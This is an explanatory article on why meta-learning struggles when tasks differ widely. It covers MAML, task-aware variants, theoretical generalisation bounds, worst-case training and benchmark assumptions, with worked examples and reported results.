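# Why meta-learning struggles with widely different tasks, and what its benchmarks miss

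## What learning to learn is, and what it assumes

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small problems so that it can learn a new one from little data. Ordinary supervised learning trains a system on a large set of examples of a single problem. A network trained this way to tell cats from dogs will generally fail to tell cats from horses, even though the two problems require much the same skills. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that in both problems the network has to find the animal in the picture and recognise the shapes of its body parts. The aim of meta-learning is to learn such shared skills once and reuse them.

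Suppose someone has one labelled photograph each of a heron, a jay, a wren, a coot and a puffin, and wants a program to sort more photographs into those five species. This is a task, meaning one learning problem with its own data and goal. The five labelled photographs are its support set, and the photographs to sort are its query set. Researchers call the task 5-way 1-shot because it has five classes with one labelled example of each. Random guessing would get 20% of the query set right. Five photographs are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so the system has to start with something useful already in place and then adjust to the five photographs, a step called adaptation.

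Meta-training is the earlier stage, which trains the part of the system that all tasks share. The training program picks five classes at random from a large collection of labelled images that includes none of the five species. It takes one image of each class as a support set and some others as a query set, lets the system adapt to the support set, and measures its errors on the query set. It then adjusts the shared part in a way that would have made those errors slightly smaller, and repeats the process with another random choice of five classes. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, describe this as a problem that "treats entire tasks as training examples". In theory, each task is drawn at random from a task distribution, the source of all the tasks.

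A small number of classes can produce many tasks. The benchmark miniImageNet has 64 training classes, which give about 900 million ordered choices of five (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021, *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*). But the tasks must differ enough that a network can't solve them all without using the support set. Otherwise it may memorise the answers, and then it fails on new tasks because it never learned to adapt.

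### The two-level objective

Let ω stand for whatever the tasks share, and θᵢ for the parameters that the system ends up with on task i. Task i has a support set Sᵢ and a query set Qᵢ, and there are M training tasks. Meta-training solves one minimisation problem with another inside it:

Outer level: choose ω to minimise (1/M) Σᵢ L(θᵢ(ω); Qᵢ)

Inner level: θᵢ(ω) is the θ that minimises L(θ; ω, Sᵢ)

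The goal is to find the shared parameters that minimize the average query loss after adaptation. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the answers get worse. For sorting images, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct class. A system that gives all five birds equal probability has a loss of 1.61 per photograph, and one that gives the right bird 90% has a loss of 0.11.

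*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey by Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), sets out the objective in essentially this form and points out an asymmetry between the levels, which is that the inner problem treats ω as fixed. The query loss is also unusual because training reduces it, whereas in ordinary learning the error on fresh examples is the test error, which researchers look at after training.

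Systems differ in what they share across tasks. In a few-shot experiment in *Second-Order Bilevel Optimization with Accelerated Convergence Rates* (2026), ω is a four-layer convolutional network that turns images into features, and θᵢ is only the last layer, a linear classifier fitted afresh to each task. Practical systems rarely solve the inner problem exactly, and many take only a few steps towards a solution. The outer level distinguishes meta-learning from plain transfer learning, in which a network trains on one problem and then trains a little more on another, with nothing in the first stage to measure how well the second will go.

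### Four forms, and where they came from

In MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced, ω is a learned starting point, a set of initial weights from which a few steps of ordinary training on the support set should give a good model. A system that uses a learned comparison learns to turn images into vectors so that images of the same class lie close together, then gives each query image the label of the support images it most resembles. In in-context learning, the model receives the support set and the query together as input and answers without any change to its weights. A learned update rule is a trained function that replaces the usual training procedure. It receives the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight, and outputs the changes to the weights.

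These forms differ in how much computation they need for a new task. A learned starting point still needs some optimisation, whereas comparison and in-context learning are fast because they need little more than a pass through the network. However, the faster methods may handle unfamiliar tasks less well. Hospedales and colleagues reported in 2020 that models which process the support set in a single pass usually did worse on tasks from outside the training distribution than methods that keep optimising.

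Learning to learn is an older idea than the deep networks now used for it. Hospedales and colleagues trace it to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that receive their own weights as input and predict updates to them, and evolutionary algorithms to find such networks. Proposals to train meta-learners by gradient descent followed in 1991. By 1998 the field had an introductory overview, by Thrun and Pratt (1998) in *Learning to Learn*, and a working definition, under which a system learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Current few-shot research took shape with Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), who trained a model to compare examples in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, and with MAML a year later. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) list applications in robotics, in healthcare, where data on one patient or disease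 is often sparse, in control systems whose parameters drift, and in preparing space missions. *Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning under Assay Heterogeneity* (2026) applies meta-learning to drug discovery, using laboratory tests of how active compounds are. Large general-purpose models increasingly show behaviour that researchers once had to build in with special training schemes.

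### How tasks differ

Task heterogeneity is the general name for differences between tasks, and it covers several things that a single accuracy figure can easily blur together.

Tasks can differ in their inputs, as when one uses everyday photographs and another uses satellite images or medical scans. They can differ in their outputs, as when one has five classes and another has twenty, or when one involves identifying a species and another predicting a weight in grams. They can also differ in difficulty, since a heron, a teapot and a lorry are easier to tell apart than three breeds of terrier. Noise can differ even when two laboratories measure the same property of the same compounds, because one laboratory's instrument may give readings that scatter twice as widely.

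The underlying rule can change between tasks even when the kind of input stays the same. Setlur and colleagues use a simplified shopping problem in which each task is one customer and the inputs are always pictures of shoes. Each customer wants shoes with two particular attributes out of 36, and the system must work out from a few examples, called the support set, which shoes have both. The same shoe can be a correct answer for one customer and a wrong one for the next, so the system needs the support set however well it recognises shoes.

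Formal definitions usually allow for only part of this variety. In the convention that Hoppmann and Scholz follow, tasks may have different losses and starting conditions, but they must share the same space of possible inputs, so their images must be all grey or all colour. Heterogeneity is not always harmful. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) trained systems on handwritten characters in tasks of 5 to 20 classes, and a version that could vary its number of outputs did better than a conventional one with a fixed number. Training on tasks that are all alike can produce a system that is good at only that kind of task.

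### The four assumptions

Vinyals and colleagues based their training procedure on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". The four assumptions below describe what must match, or at least hold, for meta-training to help. The way benchmarks are built often guarantees some of them. In open-world deployment, new kinds of task, input or class can appear without warning, so any of the four may fail. A bird-identification app used by the public is a modest example.

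#### Assumption 1: new tasks come from the training task distribution

*One-Class Domain Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes this as a standard assumption of the field, and much of the mathematical theory starts from it. Some applications come close to satisfying it. Setlur and colleagues give the example of handwriting recognition, where each writer is a task. If about 3,500 writers are split at random, the test writers come from the same population as the training writers. The bird app satisfies the assumption as long as each new user's five species come from the same pool, but no longer does if a user starts photographing mushrooms.

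The usual expectation, as *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) puts it, is that transfer improves the closer the training tasks are to the new one. An early measurement of the reverse comes from Vinyals and colleagues. They held out 118 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested on 5-way 1-shot tasks made from them. With the 118 classes chosen at random, their system scored 93.2%, against 87.6% for a baseline that matched images using the features of an ordinary classifier. With all 118 dog classes held out instead, it scored 58.8% and the baseline 59.8%. Both systems fell by around 30 points, so most of the drop cannot be the fault of meta-training; dogs are hard to tell apart, and neither system had trained on any. But the advantage of 5.6 points that meta-training had brought was gone. Vinyals and colleagues suspected the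 way they had composed the training tasks, which mixed unrelated classes and so gave no practice at fine distinctions. (Whether benchmarks with separate training and test classes satisfy assumption 1 at all is a matter of dispute.)

#### Assumption 2: support and query come from the same source

Within one task, the labelled examples should resemble the cases to be judged, but ordinary variation between photographs can prevent this. *EfficientFSL* (2026) mentions differences in background, lighting and shooting angle, any of which can move a class's support images away from its query images in the network's internal representation. A user of the bird app who labels five birds at noon and photographs the rest at dusk creates a support-query shift.

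In *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy falls when the support and query images are distorted differently, for example with noise in the support images and a change of contrast in the query images. Neither the distortions nor the classes had appeared in training. They also devised a method to counter this shift, which moves the support examples towards the query examples before comparing them. Even with this method, one-shot accuracy on small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection was 34.00% with the shift and 85.67% without it. On a distorted miniImageNet, it was 40.49% with the shift and 64.27% without it.

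Those distortions are artificial, and some are severe. The same researchers also tested a more natural shift, using one person's handwritten characters as the support set and another person's as the query set. Accuracy fell by about six points, from 99.72% to 93.63%. The size of the drop evidently depends heavily on the shift, and a benchmark that always draws both sets from one source cannot measure it.

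#### Assumption 3: answers have the expected form

For classification, this is the closed-world assumption that every query belongs to one of the classes in the support set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a model trained on cats and dogs, for which no other classes exist. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026), like most of the few-shot literature, includes the assumption in its definition of the query set, which contains only further samples from the support classes.

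A matching network weights each support image by its resemblance to the query, and the weights add up to one. If the query shows a kingfisher but the support classes are heron, jay, wren, coot and puffin, the network still divides all its confidence among those five, because no other class is available. *Open Horizons* (2025) sets a broader goal, in which a model should classify known classes, reject unknown ones, and learn new classes over time without forgetting the old ones.

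Rejecting unknown classes is possible but awkward to learn. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) adapted five video datasets so that some queries showed unknown actions. Existing few-shot models could learn to reject these queries without losing accuracy on the known classes, and the models that were strong on known classes were often better at rejection too. One technique gave erratic results, apparently because it had to learn a single representative for an unlimited set of unknown things.

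Tasks can also differ in form from what a method expects. In the handwriting tasks of Setlur and colleagues, the number of classes varies because some writers have written more distinct characters than others. The simplified version of MAML in their comparison could not run on those tasks directly, and its entry in the results is blank.

#### Assumption 4: the tasks share structure that the learner can represent

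*Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) says the key premise of meta-learning is that tasks share related model structures or data distributions. This premise is separate from assumption 1, because new tasks can come from the same source as the training tasks and still have too little in common with them for shared parameters to help. For example, when researchers divided a set of classic Atari games into training and test games, the variety among the games made meta-training hard and the benefit small, according to Hospedales and colleagues. Levels of a single game, Sonic the Hedgehog, were a narrower and easier family of tasks.

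The learner must also be able to represent what the tasks share. A simple meta-learner in the same survey converts each support set into the weights of a linear formula, which then predicts the query answers. If the true rule in every task is a curve of the same shape, the tasks have a great deal in common, but a linear formula cannot represent it. Many larger systems have a comparable limit because they learn a single ω for all tasks. This suits a task distribution with one cluster, but it suits a mixture of medical, satellite and everyday images much less well, because different clusters may need different learning strategies and may require conflicting changes to the shared parameters.

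*Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning under Assay Heterogeneity* describes two main ways researchers have tried to get round this. One is to keep a separate meta-learner for each group of tasks. The other is to infer the type of task from the support set and adjust a single meta-learner to suit. Using separate meta-learners usually requires someone to fix the number of groups in advance. This is hard to justify for drug assays because they differ through several interacting factors and may not fall into a few distinct groups.

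## What the mathematical guarantees require

Learning theorists have worked out conditions under which meta-training is sure to help. Most of their results give an upper bound on the error on a new task, provided certain assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the bound is no longer guaranteed, but the error may still be low.

### One environment, and an average over it

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) set out the model that much later work builds on. Training tasks and later tasks are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, which Baxter calls the environment. The learner uses the training tasks to choose a hypothesis space, which is a set of candidate solutions. This set should be large enough to contain a good solution for most tasks, but small enough that a few examples can identify it. Baxter gives the example of a preprocessing step that removes small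 rotations and shifts from images of handwriting, which makes every character easier to recognise.

Baxter scores a hypothesis space by the loss of its best member on a task, averaged over the environment. The theorem shows that with enough training tasks, and enough examples of each, this average is very probably at most the average training loss plus a small margin. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, the theorem requires more than 50,000 tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and few-shot systems manage with a handful of examples per task.

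As Baxter points out, a good average "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". Suppose a system sorts photographs into five classes with accuracy 0.90 on 95% of tasks and 0.20, which is chance, on the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865, the same as that of a system that scores 0.865 on every task. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how common the bad tasks can be. The share of tasks with an error of at least γ cannot exceed the average error divided by γ. Here the average error is 0.135 and the error at chance is 0.8, so at most 0.135/0.8, or about 17%, of tasks can be at chance or below. The true share is 5%, which cannot be worked out from the average alone.

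The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If users' habits change so that half their tasks are of the bad kind, average accuracy drops to 0.55 even though the system hasn't changed. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) notes that, even with a fixed mix, one can count all tasks equally or give more weight to those with more data. If each bad task had a tenth as many examples as a good one, weighting by examples would raise the average from 0.865 to about 0.896.

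### Shared features and task diversity

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, do without the random draw of tasks and instead put a condition on the training tasks themselves. In their setting a shared representation turns each input into a few features, and each task applies its own simple function to those features. The learner first estimates the representation from the training tasks. It then keeps the representation fixed and fits only the simple function to the new task. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess risk on the new task, meaning the expected loss beyond that of the true rule, is at most

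(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F) / m]

- t is the number of training tasks, and n the number of examples in each.
- m is the number of labelled examples of the new task, the size of its support set.
- H is the set of representations that the learner can choose from, and F the set of task-specific functions.
- C(·) is the complexity of a set, roughly its number of free parameters.
- ν, the Greek letter nu, is the diversity of the training tasks.

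The first term is the error caused by inaccuracies in the features. It shrinks as either n or t grows, but not below a limit set by n. The second term is the error from fitting the new task once the features are known. An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues (2016) keeps Baxter's environment. In that bound, the term corresponding to the first shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, so more examples of the same ten tasks would not lower it.

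For a model with d inputs and r linear features, learning a task alone from m examples gives a bound of order √(d/m), while learning it with well-estimated features gives one of order √(r/m). With 1,000 inputs and two features, the new task therefore needs about 500 times fewer examples to reach the same bound.

The guarantees depend on ν, which measures how diverse the training tasks are. An imperfect representation causes extra loss on both training tasks and new ones. With diverse training tasks, the extra loss on the new task that the representation suits worst is at most the average extra loss on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small constant.

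In a simple linear case, each task is to predict some quantity from a weighted sum of two features, such as a bird's beak length and leg length. Here ν is, up to a constant, the smallest singular value of AᵀA/t, where each row of A holds one task's two weights. It measures how strongly the tasks use the direction they use least.

| Weights (beak, leg) in the training tasks | ν | 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
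| Half the tasks (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half (1, 0.1), half (1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 100 |
| All (1, 0) | 0 | infinite |
| All (1, 0.1) | 0 | infinite |

If the training tasks use only beak length, diversity is zero and the bound gives no information about a task that needs leg length. This is because a representation with wingspan in place of leg length would fit the training tasks just as well, so the learner has no basis in the training data for choosing the right one. It might still learn leg length, by luck or because the network happens to be biased towards it, and then it would do well on the new task.

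If the tasks use leg length weakly, the bound is valid but loose. Its first term is 50 times larger than with an even split, and because that term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, making up the difference would take 2,500 times as many examples per training task. In the last row, every task uses both features, but always in the same proportion, so one combined feature would work for all of them and the data are not enough to separate the two.

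The theorem also requires that the true representation be among those the learner can choose, and that inputs follow the same distribution in every task. A mixture of bird photographs and satellite images would violate the condition on inputs. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) removes that condition but still requires diversity. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) also requires diversity, but in its setting a single training task can be diverse enough, because each task has many outputs and can use all the shared directions at once.

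ν depends on the true task functions, which nobody knows. It is different from the diversity coefficient that researchers compute for image benchmarks. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) calls the assumption "hard to verify in practice" and offers a second bound without it. That bound returns to Baxter's environment, and its leading term again shrinks only with the number of tasks.

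### New tasks at a distance from the old ones

Neither bound covers a task from somewhere else entirely. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analysed that case for MAML, the method that learns a starting point. They measure how far apart two tasks are by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The excess loss on a new task is then at most the excess loss on the training tasks plus 2D, where

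D = 4αG² · (average distance from the new task to each training task) + (B + 2αG²) · (distance from the new task to the pooled training tasks)

Here α is the step size used in adaptation, G is a cap on the gradients and B is a cap on the loss. More training data of the same kind does not reduce D. Giving more weight to the training tasks nearest the new one does reduce it, but that requires already knowing roughly what the new task will be.

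Fallah and colleagues conclude that the error on a distant task "could be potentially large", which is the most an upper bound can support. For photographs, this bound is uninformative even for similar tasks. Pictures of five new species never occur in the training tasks, so every distance is 1 and D exceeds B, the largest possible loss. By this measure, herons are as far from jays as teapots are. Yet the matching network of Vinyals and colleagues scored 93.2% on randomly held-out classes. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks do not have.

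Later bounds use other distances. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drops the convexity requirement and gets a bound of similar form, with a mismatch term that remains however much data there is. Liu also considers a system that trains on a broad range of tasks and then faces only a narrow part of that range. The bound for this case can get worse when weakly related tasks are added without any close to the target. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a penalty for shifted inputs that is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far probability has to move. A slight shift therefore adds only a small penalty, whereas total variation can jump to 1 for the same shift.

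### Training for the worst case

A low average loss can hide tasks with high losses, so one remedy is to minimise the largest loss instead. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) group few-shot problems, for example by alphabet, and look for the starting point that minimises the largest group loss. Their algorithm gives each group a weight. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and adjusts the starting point to reduce the weighted total loss.

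The guarantee holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. If the loss is low on every training group, it is low on any mixture of them. In the earlier example, the robust system has an accuracy of 0.80 on both kinds of task, so it would keep 0.80 under any mix. The other system is more accurate on the original mix, at 0.865, but could fall towards 0.20 if the mix changed.

Collins and colleagues tested this on sine waves and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the sine task, a network receives five points on a wave and predicts the rest. Training used 95 groups of waves with small amplitudes and 5 groups with large ones, and the test covered the whole range, including the amplitudes in between.

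| Test | Measure | MAML | Task-robust MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points | mean squared error, average | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| | mean squared error, worst group | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Omniglot 20-way 1-shot, training alphabets | accuracy in the training mix | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| | accuracy, worst alphabet | 33.9% | 82.4% |
| Omniglot 20-way 1-shot, new alphabets | accuracy, average | 67.6% | 74.3% |
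| | accuracy, worst alphabet | 49.7% | 58.4% |

On average, the robust version did slightly worse than MAML on sine waves, by an amount within the uncertainty of the measurements, and seven points worse on the training alphabets. On new alphabets, however, even its average accuracy was higher, because MAML sampled alphabets in proportion to the number of 20-character problems each could supply. An alphabet of 40 characters supplies about 600,000 times as many as one of 26, so the average that MAML optimised hardly included the smaller alphabets. With 5-way problems, where the imbalance is milder, average accuracy on new alphabets was about the same, at 93.5% for MAML and 93.1% for the robust version.

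Neither a new alphabet nor a wave of medium amplitude is a mixture of the training groups, so the theorem doesn't cover any of these test gains, though they are good experimental results.

### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that a general-purpose learner is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that in supervised learning, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the possible target functions. If all of them are equally likely, then under common loss functions no algorithm has an advantage on examples outside its training data.

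In that world, the labels on a thousand heron photographs would give no clue to the label on the next one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, so the theorems may not restrict machine learning in practice. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) argues that their valid lesson is that any procedure that learns from data alone must have some inductive bias, a built-in preference for some answers over others. A meta-learner gets part of its bias from its training tasks. No meta-learner can therefore be good at every conceivable task, but the theorems don't show that one must fail on birds, satellite images and medical scans together.

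In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) study the case where many datasets share the same best classifier, but some are much noisier guides to it than others. A learner that knows how the datasets rank can combine the good ones. Hanneke and Xu proved that, outside some favourable cases, a learner without that knowledge cannot always match it, however many examples each dataset has. Their construction needs the number of datasets to grow exponentially with the number of examples in each. The result also concerns the best achievable rate of learning, so the uninformed learner may still learn, but more slowly. Outside information would help, such as which datasets are less contaminated or closer to the target.

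### Weaker assumptions in recent bounds

Recent work relaxes some of these conditions, usually by adding others. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks made of T steps, each with D possible operations, which gives D^T tasks. About D·ln(100·D·T) randomly chosen training tasks are enough to learn the whole family. With ten operations and five steps, that is 86 training tasks for a family of 100,000. New tasks can combine the operations in new ways, but they cannot include a new operation.

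Other researchers allow some training tasks to be unrelated to the rest. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) presents a method that fits each task separately, keeps only the directions that stand out from the noise across all the fits, and then pulls each task's solution towards them. The method worked in experiments with up to 80% of tasks contaminated, but it still requires the remaining tasks to be diverse. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) assumes that most tasks have similar parameters and lets the rest be arbitrary. Earlier methods for this problem pulled the parameters of different tasks together, and their guarantees failed when some inputs hardly varied. Kim avoids this by pulling the predictions together instead.

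Both methods guarantee an error bound about as good as that for learning each task alone, even if the tasks have nothing in common. This is useful for a hospital with thousands of patient records, but much less so in few-shot learning. Huang and colleagues require at least roughly as many examples per task as there are input variables, and Kim's fallback bound is proportional to the number of input variables divided by the number of examples. If a task has only five photographs of thousands of pixels each, a guarantee of doing no worse than learning from those five alone is of little use.

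## One starting point for unlike tasks

In meta-training, MAML learns one set of initial weights, which it then adjusts to each task. This works well if the solutions to different tasks lie close together, or if a short adjustment can reach them all. Widely different tasks can break either condition.

### How MAML trains

Meta-training starts with random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
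2. For each task i, take a step of ordinary training on its support set: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; Sᵢ). The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on the query set Qᵢ.
4. Change θ to reduce the sum of these query losses: θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Qᵢ), where β is a second step size.

The program then discards the adapted weights and keeps only θ. Step 4 changes θ, the weights before adaptation, to reduce the loss after adaptation, so the calculation has to include how a change in θ would alter step 2. This involves second derivatives and an extra pass through the network. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that omits the second derivatives and needs less computation.

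For a new task, the system starts from θ and takes one or more of the same steps on the support set. MAML adds no parameters to the model and works with any model that trains by gradient descent. It can therefore be used for classification, regression and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

### Two tasks and one parameter

A model with a single parameter is enough to show which starting point this procedure prefers. Let the loss on a task be ½a(θ − c)², a bowl with its lowest point at c, where a larger a means steeper sides. The support and query sets give the same loss here, and adaptation consists of one step of size 0.1. The gradient is a(θ − c), so after the step

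θ′ − c = (1 − 0.1a)(θ − c)

For Task A, with a = 1 and c = −3, the step removes 10% of the distance to the task's optimum. For Task B, with a = 9 and c = 3, it removes 90%.

Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses with no adaptation. The best θ is then the average of the two optima, weighted by a:

(1 × (−3) + 9 × 3) / (1 + 9) = +2.4

MAML minimises the sum of the losses after the step, which are ½a(1 − 0.1a)²(θ − c)². The weights in the average are now a(1 − 0.1a)², or 0.81 for task A and 0.09 for task B:

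(0.81 × (−3) + 0.09 × 3) / (0.81 + 0.09) = −2.4

| Starting point | Loss on A, before and after the step | Loss on B, before and after the step | Total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.4 (joint training) | 14.58, then 11.81 | 1.62, then 0.02 | 11.83 |
| −2.4 (MAML) | 0.18, then 0.15 | 131.22, then 1.31 | 1.46 |

MAML's starting point is very bad for task B before adaptation, but one step corrects most of the error, and the total loss afterwards is about an eighth of what joint training gives. The starting point is better suited to the task that adaptation corrects slowly, because the step can correct most of the error on the other task. This bias doesn't depend on which task matters more to the user.

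Suppose a new task has a = 25. The factor 1 − 0.1a is −1.5, so a step overshoots the optimum and leaves θ 1.5 times as far away on the other side. This multiplies the loss by 2.25, wherever the optimum is and wherever θ started. After five steps, the loss is about 58 times what it was. Adaptation increases the loss on any task with a above 20. A step size of 0.04 would reach this task's optimum in one step but remove only 4% of the distance on task A, so no single step size is good for both tasks.

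Too little adaptation is also a problem in networks, which have many weights and a more complicated loss. In *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2024) ranked groups of miniImageNet tasks by complexity and trained MAML with a single step on each of several groups. MAML underfitted when trained on a complex group and overfitted when trained on a simple one. Their remedy encourages the system to perform similarly on similar tasks after adaptation, which assumes that task similarity can be measured.

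### Adjusting the starting point to the task

Curve fitting is a convenient test of mixed tasks because the experimenter decides how different they are. *ST-MAML* (Wang, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) used six families of functions: sine waves, straight lines, quadratic curves, cubic curves, quadratic surfaces and ripples. In each task, the system received ten noisy points from one function and had to predict the rest of it. After training on about 10,000 tasks, MAML had a mean squared error of 2.29 on new functions from the same six families. The three methods below reduce the error by moving the starting point before the gradient steps.

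*Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation* (2019) introduced MMAML, which uses two networks. The first reads the support set, infers the type of task, and outputs numbers that rescale or shift the second network's shared starting weights. The second network then takes gradient steps from the adjusted weights. In an earlier version, *Toward Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018), the adjustment stays fixed during training on the new task, so the gradient steps cannot revise it if the first network misidentifies the task type. The method assumes that a few examples are enough to identify the type.

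Hierarchically structured meta-learning (HSML) assigns each task to a cluster and adapts the starting point to that cluster. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, and Wang and colleagues report that this choice affects accuracy considerably.

ST-MAML is designed for cases where the support set does not determine the type of task. For example, a straight line and a shallow cubic curve may fit ten noisy points about equally well. A network converts each support example into a vector, averages the vectors, and outputs the mean and spread of a probability distribution over short task codes. The system draws a random code from this distribution, uses it to scale the last layer's weights and add extra features to the input, and then takes its gradient steps. Different draws can give different curves, which spread out more when the examples are few or noisy. The method does not require choosing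 a number of clusters, but it assumes that a bell-shaped distribution over a short code can describe the uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on 5-way 5-shot image tasks, with each task drawn from one of four datasets. The table omits the fourth dataset, bird photographs, on which ST-MAML scored 72.49% and MAML 68.52%. MetaSGD is a version of MAML that also learns the step size.

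| Method | Six function families, mean squared error | Textures, accuracy | Aircraft, accuracy | Fungi, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 2.29 | 44.56% | 66.18% | 51.85% |
| MetaSGD | 2.91 | 45.49% | 66.84% | 52.51% |
| MMAML | 0.52 | 45.89% | 67.31% | 53.96% |
| HSML | not tested | 48.08% | 73.49% | 56.32% |
| ST-MAML | 0.37 | 46.51% | 72.64% | 55.29% |

On the curves, ST-MAML cut the error to about a sixth of MAML's. The gains on images were much smaller, and MMAML's were only one or two points, possibly because photographs of aircraft and fungi can share many visual features, whereas a straight line and a ripple have little in common. HSML was the best of these methods on all three image datasets in the table, though a reasonable number of clusters is fairly easy to guess when the benchmark is built from four datasets.

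MetaSGD, which learns the step size, did worse than MAML on both the curves and real weather data. In the weather data, each task was one weather station in one year. The system received the temperature on 10 days and had to predict it on 100 others from measurements such as wind speed and air pressure, without knowing where the station was. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error, was about 17°F for MetaSGD, 12°F for MAML and 9°F for ST-MAML. Wang and colleagues blame the shared step size, which suited the training tasks but not the new ones.

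In the curve and image experiments, every test task came from a family or dataset that had also supplied training tasks. These experiments test whether a method can tell known kinds of task apart. They don't test how it would handle a new family of functions, a problem Wang and colleagues left to future work.

### Leaving some tasks out

All these methods learn from every training task, but *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Si, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HeTRoM, which leaves some out. HeTRoM ranks the tasks in each batch by their query loss after adaptation and updates the shared weights using only those in the middle. It discards the tasks with the highest losses, which are more likely to have wrong labels or to be unlike the others, and those with the lowest, from which the model has little left to learn.

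In one preliminary experiment in the HeTRoM paper, each batch had 15 tasks from one category of images and a single task from another, and the single task often had the highest loss. The main results compare the accuracy of HeTRoM and MAML on clean test tasks from miniImageNet, using the same small network for both.

| Training tasks | MAML | HeTRoM |
|---|---|---|
| 5-way 5-shot, clean | 63.11% | 70.45% |
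| 5-way 5-shot, wrong labels, least harmful setting | 60.25% | 68.75% |
| 5-way 5-shot, wrong labels, most harmful setting | 30.30% | 61.45% |
| 3-way 5-shot, no outlying tasks | 78.05% | 81.25% |
| 3-way 5-shot, outlier ratio 0.3 | 77.29% | 80.63% |

The evidence for dropping tasks with wrong labels is good, but it is weaker for outlying tasks, because HeTRoM's advantage over MAML was about three points with or without them. Most of that advantage probably came from dropping easy tasks. Outliers mattered more with a larger network on tieredImageNet, a bigger collection of photographs, where they lowered MAML's accuracy from 65.83% to 51.67% and HeTRoM's from 66.25% to 58.75%. Si and colleagues also added their selection rule to MetaOptNet, a stronger few-shot method. The rule made almost no difference with clean tasks (69.91% against 69.61%), but it still added about two points in the most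 harmful wrong-label setting.

HeTRoM treats a high loss as a sign of a bad task, whereas the task-robust version of MAML that Collins and colleagues developed gives groups with high losses more weight. Either can be right, depending on why the loss is high. A method should drop mislabelled tasks but keep a rare alphabet that users will need, and both can have high losses. In HeTRoM's tests on clean data, accuracy was highest when it dropped only a few high-loss tasks and fell as it dropped more. With many wrong labels, dropping more tasks helped. The right cut-off therefore depends on how noisy the data are, although a second version of HeTRoM estimates it from the spread of the losses after a short period of ordinary training.

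### Drug assays

An assay is a laboratory test of how strongly compounds act on a biological target, usually a protein. Drug researchers often have only a few measurements from each assay but access to thousands of assays, so their work is a natural use for meta-learning. The assays differ in the protein, the experimental conditions, the quantity measured and the procedure. For example, one assay uses emitted light to measure how fast an enzyme breaks down its fuel, while another counts radioactive atoms that an enzyme has attached to a protein. The same compound can score high in one and low in the other, and both results can be correct.

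*Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning under Assay Heterogeneity*, published in October 2026, tests whether these differences make meta-learning worse. The idea is that training on highly mixed assays leaves a system with a wide range of possible relationships between compounds and activity, and a handful of measurements cannot narrow that range enough.

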